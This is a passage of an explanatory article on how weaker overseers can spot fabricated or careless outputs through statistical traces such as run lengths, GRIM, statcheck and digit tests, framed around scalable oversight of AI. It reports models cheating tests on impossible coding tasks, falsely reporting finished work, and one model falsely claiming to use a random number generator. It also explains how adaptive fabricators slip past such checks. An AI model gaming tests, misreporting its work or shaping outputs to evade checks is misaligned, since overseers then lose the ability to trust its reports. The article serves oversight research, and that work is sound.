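# How weaker overseers catch stronger systems' errors through statistical traces

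## What a checker can learn without understanding the content

Invented data and careless answers tend to differ from genuine ones in ways that a person can measure without knowing the subject. Such a difference is called a statistical trace. It is a regularity in an output, or a break in one, that a checker can find using only counting and arithmetic. Statisticians use these traces to find research that presents invented data as measurements. They also matter for AI safety, because AI systems now produce a lot of work that their human and automated overseers cannot judge directly.

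### Two hundred coin tosses

A classroom exercise shows how someone without expertise can tell real data from invented data. In the version that the Hungarian educator Tamás Varga described in 1963, half of a class tosses a coin 200 times and writes down the results, while the other half writes down 200 imaginary tosses. The teacher then sorts the slips into real and invented, mostly correctly. Children who make up tosses usually avoid runs of more than four heads or tails, so Varga took the slips with a run longer than five to be the real ones. Renelle, Budgett and Chernoff (2022) recount the exercise in *Making Heads and Tails of Generation Loss*.

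Real coins produce long runs more often than most people expect, and Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, gives a quick way to see it. If we toss a coin 200 times and mark each toss after the first as S when it matches the toss before it and D when it differs, we get 199 marks, each equally likely to be S or D. Six identical tosses in a row become five S's in a row. About 100 of the marks are D's, and a run of S's can only start after a D or at the beginning. About half of those D's are followed by at least one S, which makes about 50 runs. About half of these runs, or 25, reach two S's, and halving again gives about 12 that reach three, 6 that reach four, and 3 that reach five. So 200 real tosses should contain about three runs of six or more identical results.

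The exact chance of getting at least one takes slightly more work. Let q(n) be the chance that n marks contain no five S's in a row. The first D must then fall in one of the first five places, which gives

q(n) = q(n−1)/2 + q(n−2)/4 + q(n−3)/8 + q(n−4)/16 + q(n−5)/32,

starting from q(0) = … = q(4) = 1. At n = 199 the result is 0.035. Real tosses therefore contain a run of six or more about 96.5% of the time, and an honest student hands in a slip without one only about once in 29 tries. The teacher never needs to see the coin.

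Language models have shown the same habit. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six models to flip 20 coins. A fair coin switches sides 3.5 times on average in eight tosses. Most models averaged around five, even at settings that make their word choice more random. Llama 3 opened 97.4% of its sequences with the same four tosses. At least once, a Llama model claimed to be using a random number generator, a claim that a count of switches can put in doubt. These models are old, and a current one can produce flawless tosses by running a line of code.

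### Why inventing data leaves traces

Tossing a coin repeatedly produces a realistic share of heads, number of switches between heads and tails, and mix of run lengths, with no link between toss 3 and toss 40, even though the person tossing pays no attention to any of this. Someone making up the results has to work to get each of these properties right, and fixing one tends to spoil another.

For *On Detecting Fake Coin Flip Sequences* (2008), Kouritzin, Newton and colleagues collected 345 invented sequences of 200 tosses from probability students and company employees, who had first discussed among themselves what real tosses look like. The fakers struggled to make heads come up half the time while keeping the tosses uncorrelated. Strict alternation, for example, gives the right share of heads but makes each toss predictable from the last. The cleverer fakers noticed their own patterns and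 reversed them later in the sequence, so averages over the whole sequence looked fine even though shorter stretches still showed the patterns.

Research data have far more features to imitate than coin tosses do. *Can I trust this paper?* (Anikin, 2025), a review of how to spot unreliable papers, lists several that fabricators miss. People who trim data to fit a hypothesis tend to remove outliers, which leaves too little variation. People who generate numbers by computer from realistic distributions may still leave out the correlations found in real measurements, or make the groups in a randomised study match too well. This is also why asking for raw records (the individual measurements behind a paper's averages) can be so effective. Anikin describes a journal editor, T. Miyakawa, who asked for the data behind 41 articles with suspiciously beautiful results. Authors withdrew 21 of the articles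 at once, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results. Some of those authors may just have kept poor records, so not all 40 articles were necessarily fraudulent.

Traces can be very faint, though. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, had 537 people each invent 50 strings of eight coin tosses, and warned them that an algorithm would try to tell their tosses from a computer's. They switched between heads and tails 52.68% of the time, against 50% for a fair coin. One person's strings contain only 350 chances to switch, so luck alone typically moves one person's switching rate by about 2.7 percentage points, which is as large as the trace. The trace is unmistakable across all 537 people, but a checker with a single person's output could learn almost nothing from this feature alone.

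### Impossible, improbable and contradictory outputs

Suppose a student reports that 200 tosses came up heads 50.3% of the time. That is impossible, because the share of heads in 200 tosses must be a multiple of 0.5%. An impossible output is the cleanest evidence a checker can get, because finding it takes only arithmetic and luck cannot explain it. The GRIM test applies the same reasoning to averages in psychology papers. The error may still be innocent. For example, the student may have lost count of one toss, since 100 heads out of 199 rounds to 50.3%.

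The missing run of six is weaker evidence, since honest tossing could produce a sequence without one, but seldom does. To call an output improbable, a checker needs a reference distribution, which is an account of how genuine outputs of the same kind behave. The checker also needs some idea of how a fake would differ. *Should you believe that this coin is fair?* points out that a fair coin gives every exact sequence of N tosses the same probability, 1/2^N, so two hundred alternating tosses are as likely as any other sequence of that length. They look suspicious because people who invent tosses alternate too much.

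An improbable pattern can easily mislead a checker who picks it out after seeing the data. Schilling describes a 1992 Los Angeles recount in which one candidate's ballots kept turning up in long runs, including eight in a row in one precinct. That candidate had 51.6% of the precinct's 252 votes, so the longest run to expect was about seven. At Monte Carlo in 1913, black came up 26 times in a row at roulette. The chance that 26 given spins will all land on one colour, red or black, is about 1 in 68 million. But Schilling guesses that honest roulette wheels have spun half a billion times in all, which is enough to expect a run of about 27 somewhere. A checker who screens thousands of papers can likewise expect to find improbable patterns that arose by chance.

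A checker can detect a contradiction without a reference distribution. If the student reports 104 heads in the 200 tosses and later mentions 98 tails, at least one of the numbers is wrong, though the checker cannot tell which. Consistency checks on language models work the same way, for instance by catching a model that gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening. These checks miss errors when a source is wrong but consistent.

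### "Not produced as claimed" is not the same as "false"

Most tests of this kind give evidence about where an output came from rather than whether its conclusion is true. A student who invents 200 coin tosses and concludes that the coin is fair has faked the data but is probably right about the coin. A scientist can likewise invent an experiment whose conclusion later turns out to be true.

Data can pass statistical checks and still be wrong, which is worse for the checker than the reverse. A scale that reads two kilograms too heavy produces weights with natural scatter, ordinary digits and the expected correlations with height and age. Every weight is wrong, but the data would pass nearly any test for fabrication because they came from real measurements. Contradictions are the main case where a checker can be sure of an error without understanding the content, since two incompatible statements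 cannot both be true. An impossible number is also wrong as stated, but the finding it supports may still hold once the number is corrected.

The tests therefore catch some kinds of failure much better than others. Among honest errors, slips in copying or calculating can leave impossible or contradictory numbers, but a faulty instrument or a mistaken assumption usually leaves no trace unless someone compares the result with another source. Carelessness, such as guessing at values or skipping a step and filling in the answer, is the easiest to catch. The careless party doesn't try to imitate the real process, so any of the three kinds of evidence may turn up. A deliberate deceiver who doesn't know the tests leaves the same traces, but an adaptive fabricator, who shapes the output to pass the tests, leaves far fewer.

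These checks don't show whether an error was deliberate. An impossible average can come from a typing mistake or from fraud, and a checker who wants to know which has to ask for the records.

### Measuring how good a test is

A p-value is the chance that the claimed process, if it really ran, would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 200 tosses, the p-value is 0.035 if the longest run is five and about 0.0007 if it is four. Neither number is the probability that the student cheated, which also depends on how many students cheat and how they do it.

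To measure how well a test works, a checker tries it on outputs of known origin. For example, the teacher might have four invented slips, with longest runs of 3, 4, 6 and 9, and five real ones, with longest runs of 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11. Flagging every slip whose longest run is under 6 catches two of the four invented slips, a true positive rate of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the five real ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Flagging every slip whose longest run is under 10 raises the true positive rate to 100% and the false positive rate to 60%.

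Because the rates change with the threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that the test scores a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The nine slips make 20 pairs of one invented and one real slip, and in 16 of them the invented slip's longest run is shorter than the real slip's, so the AUROC is 0.80. The AUROC can make a test look more useful than it is to an overseer who can tolerate only one false alarm in a hundred, for whom only the rates at that threshold matter.

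Kouritzin and colleagues tested Varga's rule on a mix of 345 invented coin-flip sequences and 345 real ones, and it sorted 67% of them correctly. Since about 96.5% of real sequences pass the rule, it must have caught only about 38% of the invented ones. These fakers had thought about the problem, and many had evidently learned to include a long run. Another method compared the number of runs of lengths four, five, six and seven with the numbers expected. With the threshold set to let 95% of real sequences pass, it sorted 89% correctly, which implies that it caught about 82% of the invented ones. The best method, which also modelled how fakers change strategy along the way, reached 91%, though with settings that the researchers chose because they performed best.

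So informed fakers evaded one simple rule, but detectors that combined several features usually caught them. The experiment did help the detectors by requiring each faker to finish a sequence in a single sitting. The researchers required this because they thought breaks might weaken the fakers' memory of recent tosses enough to make the traces insignificant.

### Why a weaker overseer needs this kind of evidence

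Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker overseer, whether a person, a program or a smaller model, reliably supervise a stronger AI system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines the field's aim in nearly those words. Earlier definitions differ a little. Amodei and colleagues (2016) stressed making good use of limited human attention during training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) stressed systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which cites both, reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

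Many proposals have the overseer judge arguments. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it, which is closer to how most people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that experiments have found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The paper proposes that users accept an answer based only on passed checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. Statistical traces are also unaffected by persuasion, since a persuasive explanation does not change the length of a run. But they have no guaranteed bound on error, because their error rates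 come from experiments and hold only for fabricators who resemble those tested.

Overseers need such evidence even if AI systems don't plot against them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute set plotting aside and still expect reviewers to miss many errors. Training on human approval rewards work that looks correct, so the errors that survive are the ones people fail to notice. Models also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them, and people may be unable to follow some future arguments. The paper cites failures in current models too. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples.

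Statistical traces are well suited to catching false reports of finished work, because the system claims a process that never ran. But much of what worries Bowkis and colleagues is bad judgement about what genuine experiments mean. These tests would miss a wrong interpretation of real data, just as they would miss a scale that reads two kilograms heavy. The tests also need a reference distribution, which is hard to get for work beyond human ability. Anyone can toss a coin 200 times to see how real tosses behave, but nobody has a stock of outputs known to be genuine for such work. An overseer there has to use a reference distribution from easier tasks, or look for impossible or contradictory results, which doesn't require one.

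## Reported numbers that arithmetic rules out

The share of heads in 200 tosses must be a multiple of 0.5%, and averages in psychology papers are limited in a similar way. Psychologists often ask people to rate something in whole numbers, say from 1 to 7, and publish only the average. Because the ratings must add up to a whole number, a reader who knows how many people answered can work out which averages are possible. In *The GRIM test* (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means), Brown and Heathers (2016) turned this into a check that takes a few seconds on a calculator.

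### Which averages are possible

Brown and Heathers illustrate the test with a made-up study in which 28 people drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The study reports an average of 5.19. The check goes like this:

1. Multiply the average by the number of people: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Take the whole numbers on either side, 145 and 146. These are the only totals that could give an average near 5.19.
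3. Divide each by 28 and round to two decimals: 145/28 gives 5.18 and 146/28 gives 5.21.
4. Compare with the reported average. Neither result is 5.19, so no set of 28 whole-number ratings has that average.

The reported average of 3.87 for the comparison group of 27 people is also impossible, because the nearest possible totals, 104 and 105, give averages of 3.85 and 3.89.

In the story behind the example, the true averages were 4.79 and 4.27, and the difference between them was too small to be statistically significant. The researcher added 0.40 to one and subtracted 0.40 from the other. But possible averages of 28 whole numbers are 1/28, or about 0.036, apart. Since 0.40 is 11.2 of those steps, the altered average fell between two possible values. Brown and Heathers also made a mistake, because the supposedly true 4.27 is impossible for 27 people. 115/27 rounds to 4.26, and 116/27 rounds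 to 4.30.

The test is more likely to catch a wrong average when the group is small. There are 100 two-decimal numbers from 5.00 to 5.99, and with 28 people only 28 of them are possible averages, so a wrong average with random decimals fails the test 72% of the time. For N people the chance of failing is about 1 − N/100, which is 90% for 10 people and 50% for 50. At N = 100 or more, the possible averages are at most 0.01 apart, so every two-decimal number passes, whether or not it is right.

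A guide to the R software package scrutiny, scrutiny's *GRIM*, gives the general formula. If each person's score is the average of L questions and the paper reports D decimals, the chance of failure is

P = max(0, 1 − N × L / 10^D).

Averaging several questions weakens the test because it makes more averages possible. With 40 people and three questions, N × L is 120 and the test is useless. Reporting more decimals strengthens the test. A percentage with one decimal is a fraction with three decimals, so GRIM can check percentages for groups of up to 1,000. For example, 32.5% of 438 people is impossible, since 142 people are 32.4% and 143 are 32.6%.

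The check is also more likely to catch an error when a paper contains several wrong numbers. Brown and Heathers give the example of six mistyped averages from groups of 75. Each has a 75% chance of passing the check, but the chance that all six pass is only 17.8%.

### Standard deviations

Papers usually report a standard deviation (SD) next to each average, which measures how widely the individual ratings spread. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, extended the idea to these numbers. Anaya had a computer list the possible spreads for small sets of whole numbers and noticed that they follow a repeating pattern. The reason is easiest to see through the sum of the squared ratings, Q. If the ratings add up to S, then

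SD² = (Q − S²/N) / (N − 1).

Q must be a whole number. It must also be even when S is even and odd when S is odd, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even. Suppose the 28 Kool-Aid drinkers had reported a possible average, 5.21, which means a total of 146. Then Q must be even, and neighbouring SDs fare very differently:

| Reported SD | Q must lie between | Whole number in that range | Verdict |
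|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 809.41 and 810.13 | 810 | possible |
| 1.35 | 810.13 and 810.86 | none | impossible |
| 1.36 | 810.86 and 811.59 | 811, which is odd | impossible |
| 1.37 | 811.59 and 812.33 | 812 | possible |

The range of Q grows with both the sample and the SD. Its width is roughly 0.02 × SD × (N − 1), and once it reaches 2, the range always contains a suitable number. With an SD of 2, this happens at 51 people, the same limit Anaya found in simulations. For SDs below 1, the test stays useful in much larger samples. At 99 people, GRIM catches only 1% of random averages, but 56% of the combinations of a possible average and a random SD below 1 are still impossible. Software now often uses an algebraic version of the test that Allard published in 2018, which runs GRIM first, as scrutiny's *GRIMMER* explains.

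### Rebuilding the data

GRIM and GRIMMER don't account for a scale's minimum and maximum. If ten people answer on a scale from 1 to 5 and average 4.9, nine must have answered 5 and one must have answered 4, so the SD has to be 0.32. An SD of 0.99 would pass GRIMMER even though it would require an answer above 5.

SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) closes this gap by trying to rebuild the data. *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. The program starts with any set of whole numbers within the scale that has the right average. It then raises one number and lowers another by the same amount, which keeps the average the same, and repeats this to bring the SD closer to the reported one. When the SD matches, the program has found a dataset that could have produced the reported statistics. Running it again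 gives others. Because the search is random, failing to find a dataset doesn't quite prove that none exists. A slower program called CORVIDS lists every solution, so it can determine whether one exists for small samples.

Heathers and colleagues used SPRITE on papers by the food researcher Brian Wansink. One paper reported that 401 men gave steak or beef an average rating of 3.2 out of 5 as a comfort food, and that 77% of them rated it 4 or 5. GRIM can't check an average with one decimal for a group that large. But the lowest possible average, with 77% answering 4 and everyone else answering 1, is about 3.3, so at least one of the two reported numbers is wrong.

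Another Wansink paper reported that 45 schoolchildren took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with an SD of 19.9. For those numbers to be possible, at least one child must have taken about 40 carrots. If none took more than that, about half the children must have taken none and most of the others around 40. In more natural-looking distributions, some children would have taken even more. The reported numbers are therefore improbable rather than impossible, and recognizing this requires some idea of how many carrots a child is likely to take. Wansink later explained in a correction that these were "matchstick" carrots, each a quarter of a carrot, which makes the numbers much easier to believe. The correction also changed the children's ages and every average in the table. The journal eventually retracted the paper, citing a problem with the funding attribution.

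Heathers and colleagues warn users not to treat a strangely shaped distribution as suspicious on its own. Answers to a divisive moral question, for example, should cluster at both ends of the scale, so a smooth hump in the middle would be the odd result. A checker who wants to flag unlikely data, and not just impossible numbers, therefore again needs a reference distribution.

### Recomputing p-values

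A psychology paper typically reports a test statistic (such as t or F, which compares an effect with the noise in the data), its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a reader can recompute it and compare it with the reported one. The program statcheck automates this check by converting an article to plain text and searching for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association. Unlike GRIM, it works for samples of any size.

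Statcheck has to allow for rounding. Suppose a paper reports t = 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and p < .05. Recomputing from exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, which looks like an error that turned a non-significant result into a significant one. But the unrounded t could have been anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which allows p-values from .0498 to .0613. Statcheck accepts the result because part of that range is below .05.

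Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% contained at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and 12.9% contained a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant. Mismatches that changed significance affected 1.4% of all results, and were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). This difference might mean that some researchers deliberately adjust their p-values, but researchers may also double-check only the results they dislike, or journals may be more likely to publish errors that make a result look significant.

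Statcheck makes mistakes too. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a hand check of 49 articles, it had read only 67.5% of the results, mostly because it skips tables and results in unusual formats. It also flagged 7.2% of the p-values it read, against 4.3% in the hand check. Some of the difference arose because statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error, and some because it doesn't recognise p-values adjusted for multiple tests. A real mismatch may also come from a trivial typo, such as F = 1.203 instead of 12.03, which creates a serious contradiction even when the p-value is right.

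Checking averages and test statistics together can help distinguish a typing error from fabrication. Brown and Heathers imagine two groups of 44 people with averages of 5.36 and 4.77, which give t = 2.31. If the researcher mistypes the first average as 5.63, it fails the GRIM test, and the printed averages give t = 3.36 instead of the reported 2.31. That mismatch suggests a copying error. If an impossible average instead matches its reported t and p-values exactly, someone may have made up the averages and entered them into an online calculator.

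### How common impossible averages are

Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 articles from three leading psychology journals, published between 2011 and 2015. They chose articles containing the word "Likert", the usual name for this kind of rating scale. They set 189 aside, mainly because these had no suitable whole-number data or their groups were too large for the test. Of the 71 they could test, 36 contained at least one average or percentage that looked impossible. They judged the problems minor in 15 articles, moderate in 5 and substantial in 16.

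Impossible numbers appeared in about half of the testable articles, but in only 14% of all the articles examined. The share among the untestable articles is unknown, because GRIM can't detect errors in large groups.

Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 articles in their survey with moderate or substantial problems, and got data or a detailed answer for nine. All nine contained reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind that GRIM detects. Most of the causes were mundane. Several papers gave the wrong sample size, for example because the researchers had excluded participants from the analysis but not from the count. Others had missing answers or miscopied numbers, and one research team had selected the wrong spreadsheet cells, so one group's average and SD were treated as two more participants in the next group. Brown and Heathers report no invented data among the nine.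 Some articles still needed extensive corrections, two according to the preprint and three according to the 2017 journal version, *The GRIM Test*.

The other twelve requests produced no data. Five sets of authors refused, four agreed but never delivered, two didn't reply and one author could not be found. Anyone who had invented data would probably be among these twelve, so the nine innocent explanations are weak evidence of how often an impossible average results from fraud. Measuring that requires papers whose status is already known, as in Crone's comparison of retracted and control papers.

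The data of the author who had disappeared turned up later, and Brown tells the story in *From the GRIM archive* (2025). The paper claimed that people who had just swallowed a bitter drink judged moral offences more harshly, and 7 of the 12 averages in one table failed GRIM. One was 1.76 for a group of 18, but the nearest possible average is 1.78, from a total of 32. The authors had swapped the sizes of two groups. With the correct 21 people, a total of 37 gives 1.76. This harmless mistake had caused all seven failures, so a long list of impossible averages is not necessarily a long list of errors. Reading the data revealed something more troubling, a second set of ratings that the paper never mentions. These measured how appalling people found each offence, and the drinks made no significant difference to them (p = .091).

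### What the checker still has to know

An overseer who doesn't understand the work can use these tests, because none of them requires an opinion on whether bitter drinks affect moral judgement. The checker does need to know how the number was produced. A July 2026 commentary, *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, describes how people have misused GRIM in public criticism of papers, and most of the mistakes come from misreading what was averaged.

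In one dispute, a critic applied GRIM to studies claiming that men respond to the scent of sexually aroused women, and several averages looked impossible. The researchers replied that each person's score combined two or three ratings, so the right number to multiply by was two or three times the number of participants. Some of the impossible averages then became possible. Age causes similar trouble, because some researchers record it in whole years and others calculate it from dates of birth. A dropped zero can also cause trouble. For 16 people, an average of 3.4 is possible if the authors rounded to one decimal, but 3.40 is not.

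The sample size is often uncertain as well. The scrutiny guide discusses a study that reported averages of 5.3 and 4.71 for two groups with 40 people in total. A group of 20 cannot have an average of 4.71, but both averages are possible if the groups had 23 and 17 people.

Rounding rules make some verdicts debatable. In a trial with 40 cancer patients in each group, one reported average was 5.67. A total of 227 divided by 40 is 5.675, which ordinarily rounds to 5.68, so the commentary counts 5.67 as a borderline failure. Brown and Heathers would accept it because they allow rounding in either direction in such cases. Their rule seems better for anyone about to make an accusation, since software packages differ in how they round a final 5. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values.

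These tests require careful reading, which limits how far a weak model can run them unaided. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract averages and sample sizes from 40 of the articles in Brown and Heathers' survey, and did the arithmetic with ordinary code. The script flagged 117 averages as impossible. Brown and Heathers had marked 61 in the same articles, and only 20 appeared on both lists. GPT-4o overlooked averages in tables, matched averages to the wrong groups and often couldn't tell whether the underlying data were whole numbers. Brown and Heathers hadn't marked every impossible average, so a few of the extra flags may have been right. The same approach worked much better for statcheck, with 97–99% accuracy, because the numbers statcheck needs usually appear together in one sentence. Current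 models are far ahead of GPT-4o and may well read papers better.

### Why computed averages always pass

If someone invents 28 whole numbers and calculates their average in a spreadsheet, the average will pass GRIM, just as it would if the numbers came from real people. The SD will pass GRIMMER for the same reason. If the fabricator also runs the significance test in ordinary software and copies the results correctly, statcheck will find nothing. SPRITE can rebuild the invented dataset, but the dataset will arouse suspicion only if its shape is odd.

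Anaya acknowledges this weakness but replies that inventing a whole dataset takes more work than inventing a few averages. That is true for someone typing ratings by hand, but a short program can generate thousands in a second. These tests therefore catch people who invent or alter summary statistics without producing data to match, and they also catch many honest mistakes. If someone invents the raw records first and calculates the summary from them, any traces of fabrication will be in the records themselves.

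## Patterns in first and last digits

Raw records give a checker far more to examine than an average and standard deviation do, including the individual digits. In many kinds of genuine data, the first digits follow a known pattern and the last digits are close to random. People who invent numbers often get one or both wrong. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* applies the same idea to elections, treating a surplus of certain digits in polling-station results as a possible sign of invented counts.

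### Why so many numbers start with 1

In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the first pages of a book of logarithm tables were more worn than the later ones. As *Benford's Law and articles of scientific journals* recounts, Newcomb inferred that scientists looked up numbers starting with 1 more often than numbers starting with 2, and so on up to 9. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered the pattern in 1938 and confirmed it on 20,229 numbers from 22 areas, including river lengths, populations and death rates, according to Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*. Benford's law gives the chance that a number's first non-zero digit is d:

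P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth is the easiest explanation for why more numbers start with 1 than with 9, and Kennedy and Yam use it in *On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures* (2020). Suppose a town of 1,000 people grows by 5% a year. Its population starts with a 1 until it doubles to 2,000, which takes 14.2 years. Growing from 9,000 to 10,000 is an increase of only 11% and takes 2.2 years. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 47.2 years in total, so the population starts with 1 for 30.1% of that time and with 9 for 4.6%. The cycle then repeats between 10,000 and 100,000.

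Data that don't grow can also follow the law if they spread fairly smoothly over several powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, numbers that start with 1 take up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the same share from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000. There is no reason to expect a dataset that covers only part of one of these ranges to follow the law.

### Why last digits should be nearly random

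The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which investigates fraud in federally funded health research, explains the other test in *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*. Three counts of the same radioactive sample might be 5179, 5118 and 5134. The 5 and the 1 reflect how radioactive the sample is, but the last digits are noise. In a large set of such counts, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about 10% of the time. A fabricator has to choose the left-hand digits carefully to make the count believable, but may fill in the rest with whatever comes to mind.

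Even people who try to choose random digits find it hard. In an experiment reported in *Data fabrication* (Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman, 1995), people made up three-digit lottery numbers that were supposed to look random. Among the 8,280 digits they produced, 1 was the most common, followed by 2 and 3, and 5 was the rarest.

A chi-square test measures how uneven a set of digits is. Suppose a notebook contains 100 handwritten counts, so that each final digit should appear about 10 times. For each digit, the checker squares the difference between the actual and expected number and divides by the expected number:

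| Final digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times it appears | 4 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| (Difference from 10)² / 10 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The bottom row adds up to 18.4. Random digits give a total above 16.9 only 5% of the time, and 18.4 or more about 3% of the time. The notebook therefore fails at the usual 5% threshold, but so would about 5% of honest notebooks. The first-digit test works the same way, but takes its expected numbers from Benford's law and uses a threshold of 15.5.

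### The Imanishi-Kari case

*Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) traces the last-digit test to a fraud dispute. In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four colleagues reported in the journal *Cell* that inserting a gene into mice had changed the antibodies the mice produced. A junior researcher, Margot O'Toole, thought some notebook pages contradicted the paper. The dispute reached Congress, and the Secret Service examined the notebooks. In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) charged Imanishi-Kari with fabricating data and proposed a ten-year ban from federal research funding, according to the health department's notice *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996).

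Mosimann, ORI's statistician, found that one set of Imanishi-Kari's handwritten radiation counts favoured the digits 1, 3, 7 and 8, while the comparison data showed no such preference. He concluded that the counts were fabricated. The appeals panel rejected that inference in *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) because the handwritten counts included rounded numbers, so the favoured digits might have come from a rounding habit. Most of the comparison data came straight from the counting machine's printed tapes. Mosimann had a computer round those numbers too, but the panel compared a surviving tape with Imanishi-Kari's handwritten copy and found that she rounded differently.

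Mosimann had also tested each number's last nonzero digit instead of its true last digit, unless that nonzero digit was also the number's first. In 27,000, this picks out the 7, which stands for thousands of counts and so isn't just noise.

A second analysis had similar problems. Repeated counts of a single radioactive source follow a Poisson distribution, and Mosimann tested whether the questioned counts fitted a mixture of up to nine Poisson distributions. He stopped at nine because the computer could not handle more. ORI never established that counts from many different samples should fit such a mixture. The result also depended on how he grouped the numbers. One questioned dataset failed the test in groups of ten but passed in groups of thirty.

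ORI's other statistician testified that he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone. In June 1996 the panel ruled that ORI had not proved its charges and recommended no ban. It cleared Imanishi-Kari of all 19 counts, according to Ehrlich's letter *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*. None of the data in the statistical analyses had appeared in the *Cell* paper.

The panel said it was judging these particular analyses, not the general value of statistics in fraud cases. ORI describes two other cases in which last digits supported the investigators' findings. In one, a notebook mixed genuine and invented counts. Investigators knew which were invented because the researcher had never cut the radioactive spots out of the experimental sheets, so no machine could have counted them. The last digits were unevenly distributed in the invented counts but not in the genuine ones. Comparing numbers from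 the same notebook avoids much of the trouble in the Imanishi-Kari case, but here the physical evidence had already shown which counts were invented.

### When honest data fail

Each test is valid only under certain conditions:

| | First digits | Last digits |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Several powers of ten | Wide compared with the last decimal place |
| Cut-offs | No imposed minimum or maximum | No pile-up of values at a limit |
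| Rounding | No preference for round numbers | Every digit recorded as measured |
| Sample size | At least 45, and preferably 200 or more | At least 50 |

Hartgerink suggests that data for the first-digit test should range from 1 to 1,000,000, but psychology data rarely do. In a simple reaction-time task, for example, most people respond in 300 to 900 milliseconds, so almost no reaction times start with 1 or 2. Benford's law predicts that 48% of them would. Genuine reaction times would therefore fail the test badly.

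Cut-offs distort digit patterns even when the data span a wide range. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (Eckhartt and Ruxton, 2023) gives the example of studies that time how long an animal takes to leave a shelter. Researchers usually stop timing after a set period and record the maximum time for every animal still inside, which adds many copies of the same digits.

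The minimum sample sizes in the table follow a rule of thumb of five numbers per possible digit, which gives 45 for the nine first digits and 50 for the ten last digits. Detecting a moderate departure takes more data. Eckhartt and Ruxton recommend at least 200 numbers for Benford's law, and Crone and Green put the minimum at 250.

Last digits depend heavily on how someone recorded the numbers. For *Legal Defenses to the Use of Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data*, Walter and Richards measured the distances on a map from the town of Brady, Texas, to 50 places along the state's border, and then invented a second set. With measurements to the nearest 1/64 of an inch, the chi-square total was 8.0 for the real distances and 6.8 for the invented ones, so both sets passed. When they measured the real distances to the nearest quarter of an inch, only four final digits were possible and the total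 rose to 89.6. Changing the units also affected the results. At one hypothetical map scale, the real distances in kilometres scored 21.2 and failed, while the invented ones scored 8.4 and passed. Fifty numbers is the minimum for this test, so it isn't surprising that the invented set passed. The false alarms are more worrying, because they came from ordinary choices about precision and units.

Evenly spread last digits can also be suspicious. The blog Data Colada, which investigates doubtful research data, examined car mileages that customers had supposedly written down by hand. People tend to round large numbers, and the first set of readings contained many round ones. The second set showed no sign of rounding, as would be expected if a random number generator had produced it. A checker therefore has to know how people recorded the numbers before deciding which pattern to expect.

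### Tests on suspect data

Eckhartt and Ruxton tried Benford's law on papers about animal "personality", which rely on timings like those above. They searched for papers that Royal Society journals had retracted over data problems and found only two with suitable public data, both about social spiders. For comparison, they chose three similar papers that nobody had publicly questioned. They left out the times at the artificial maximum.

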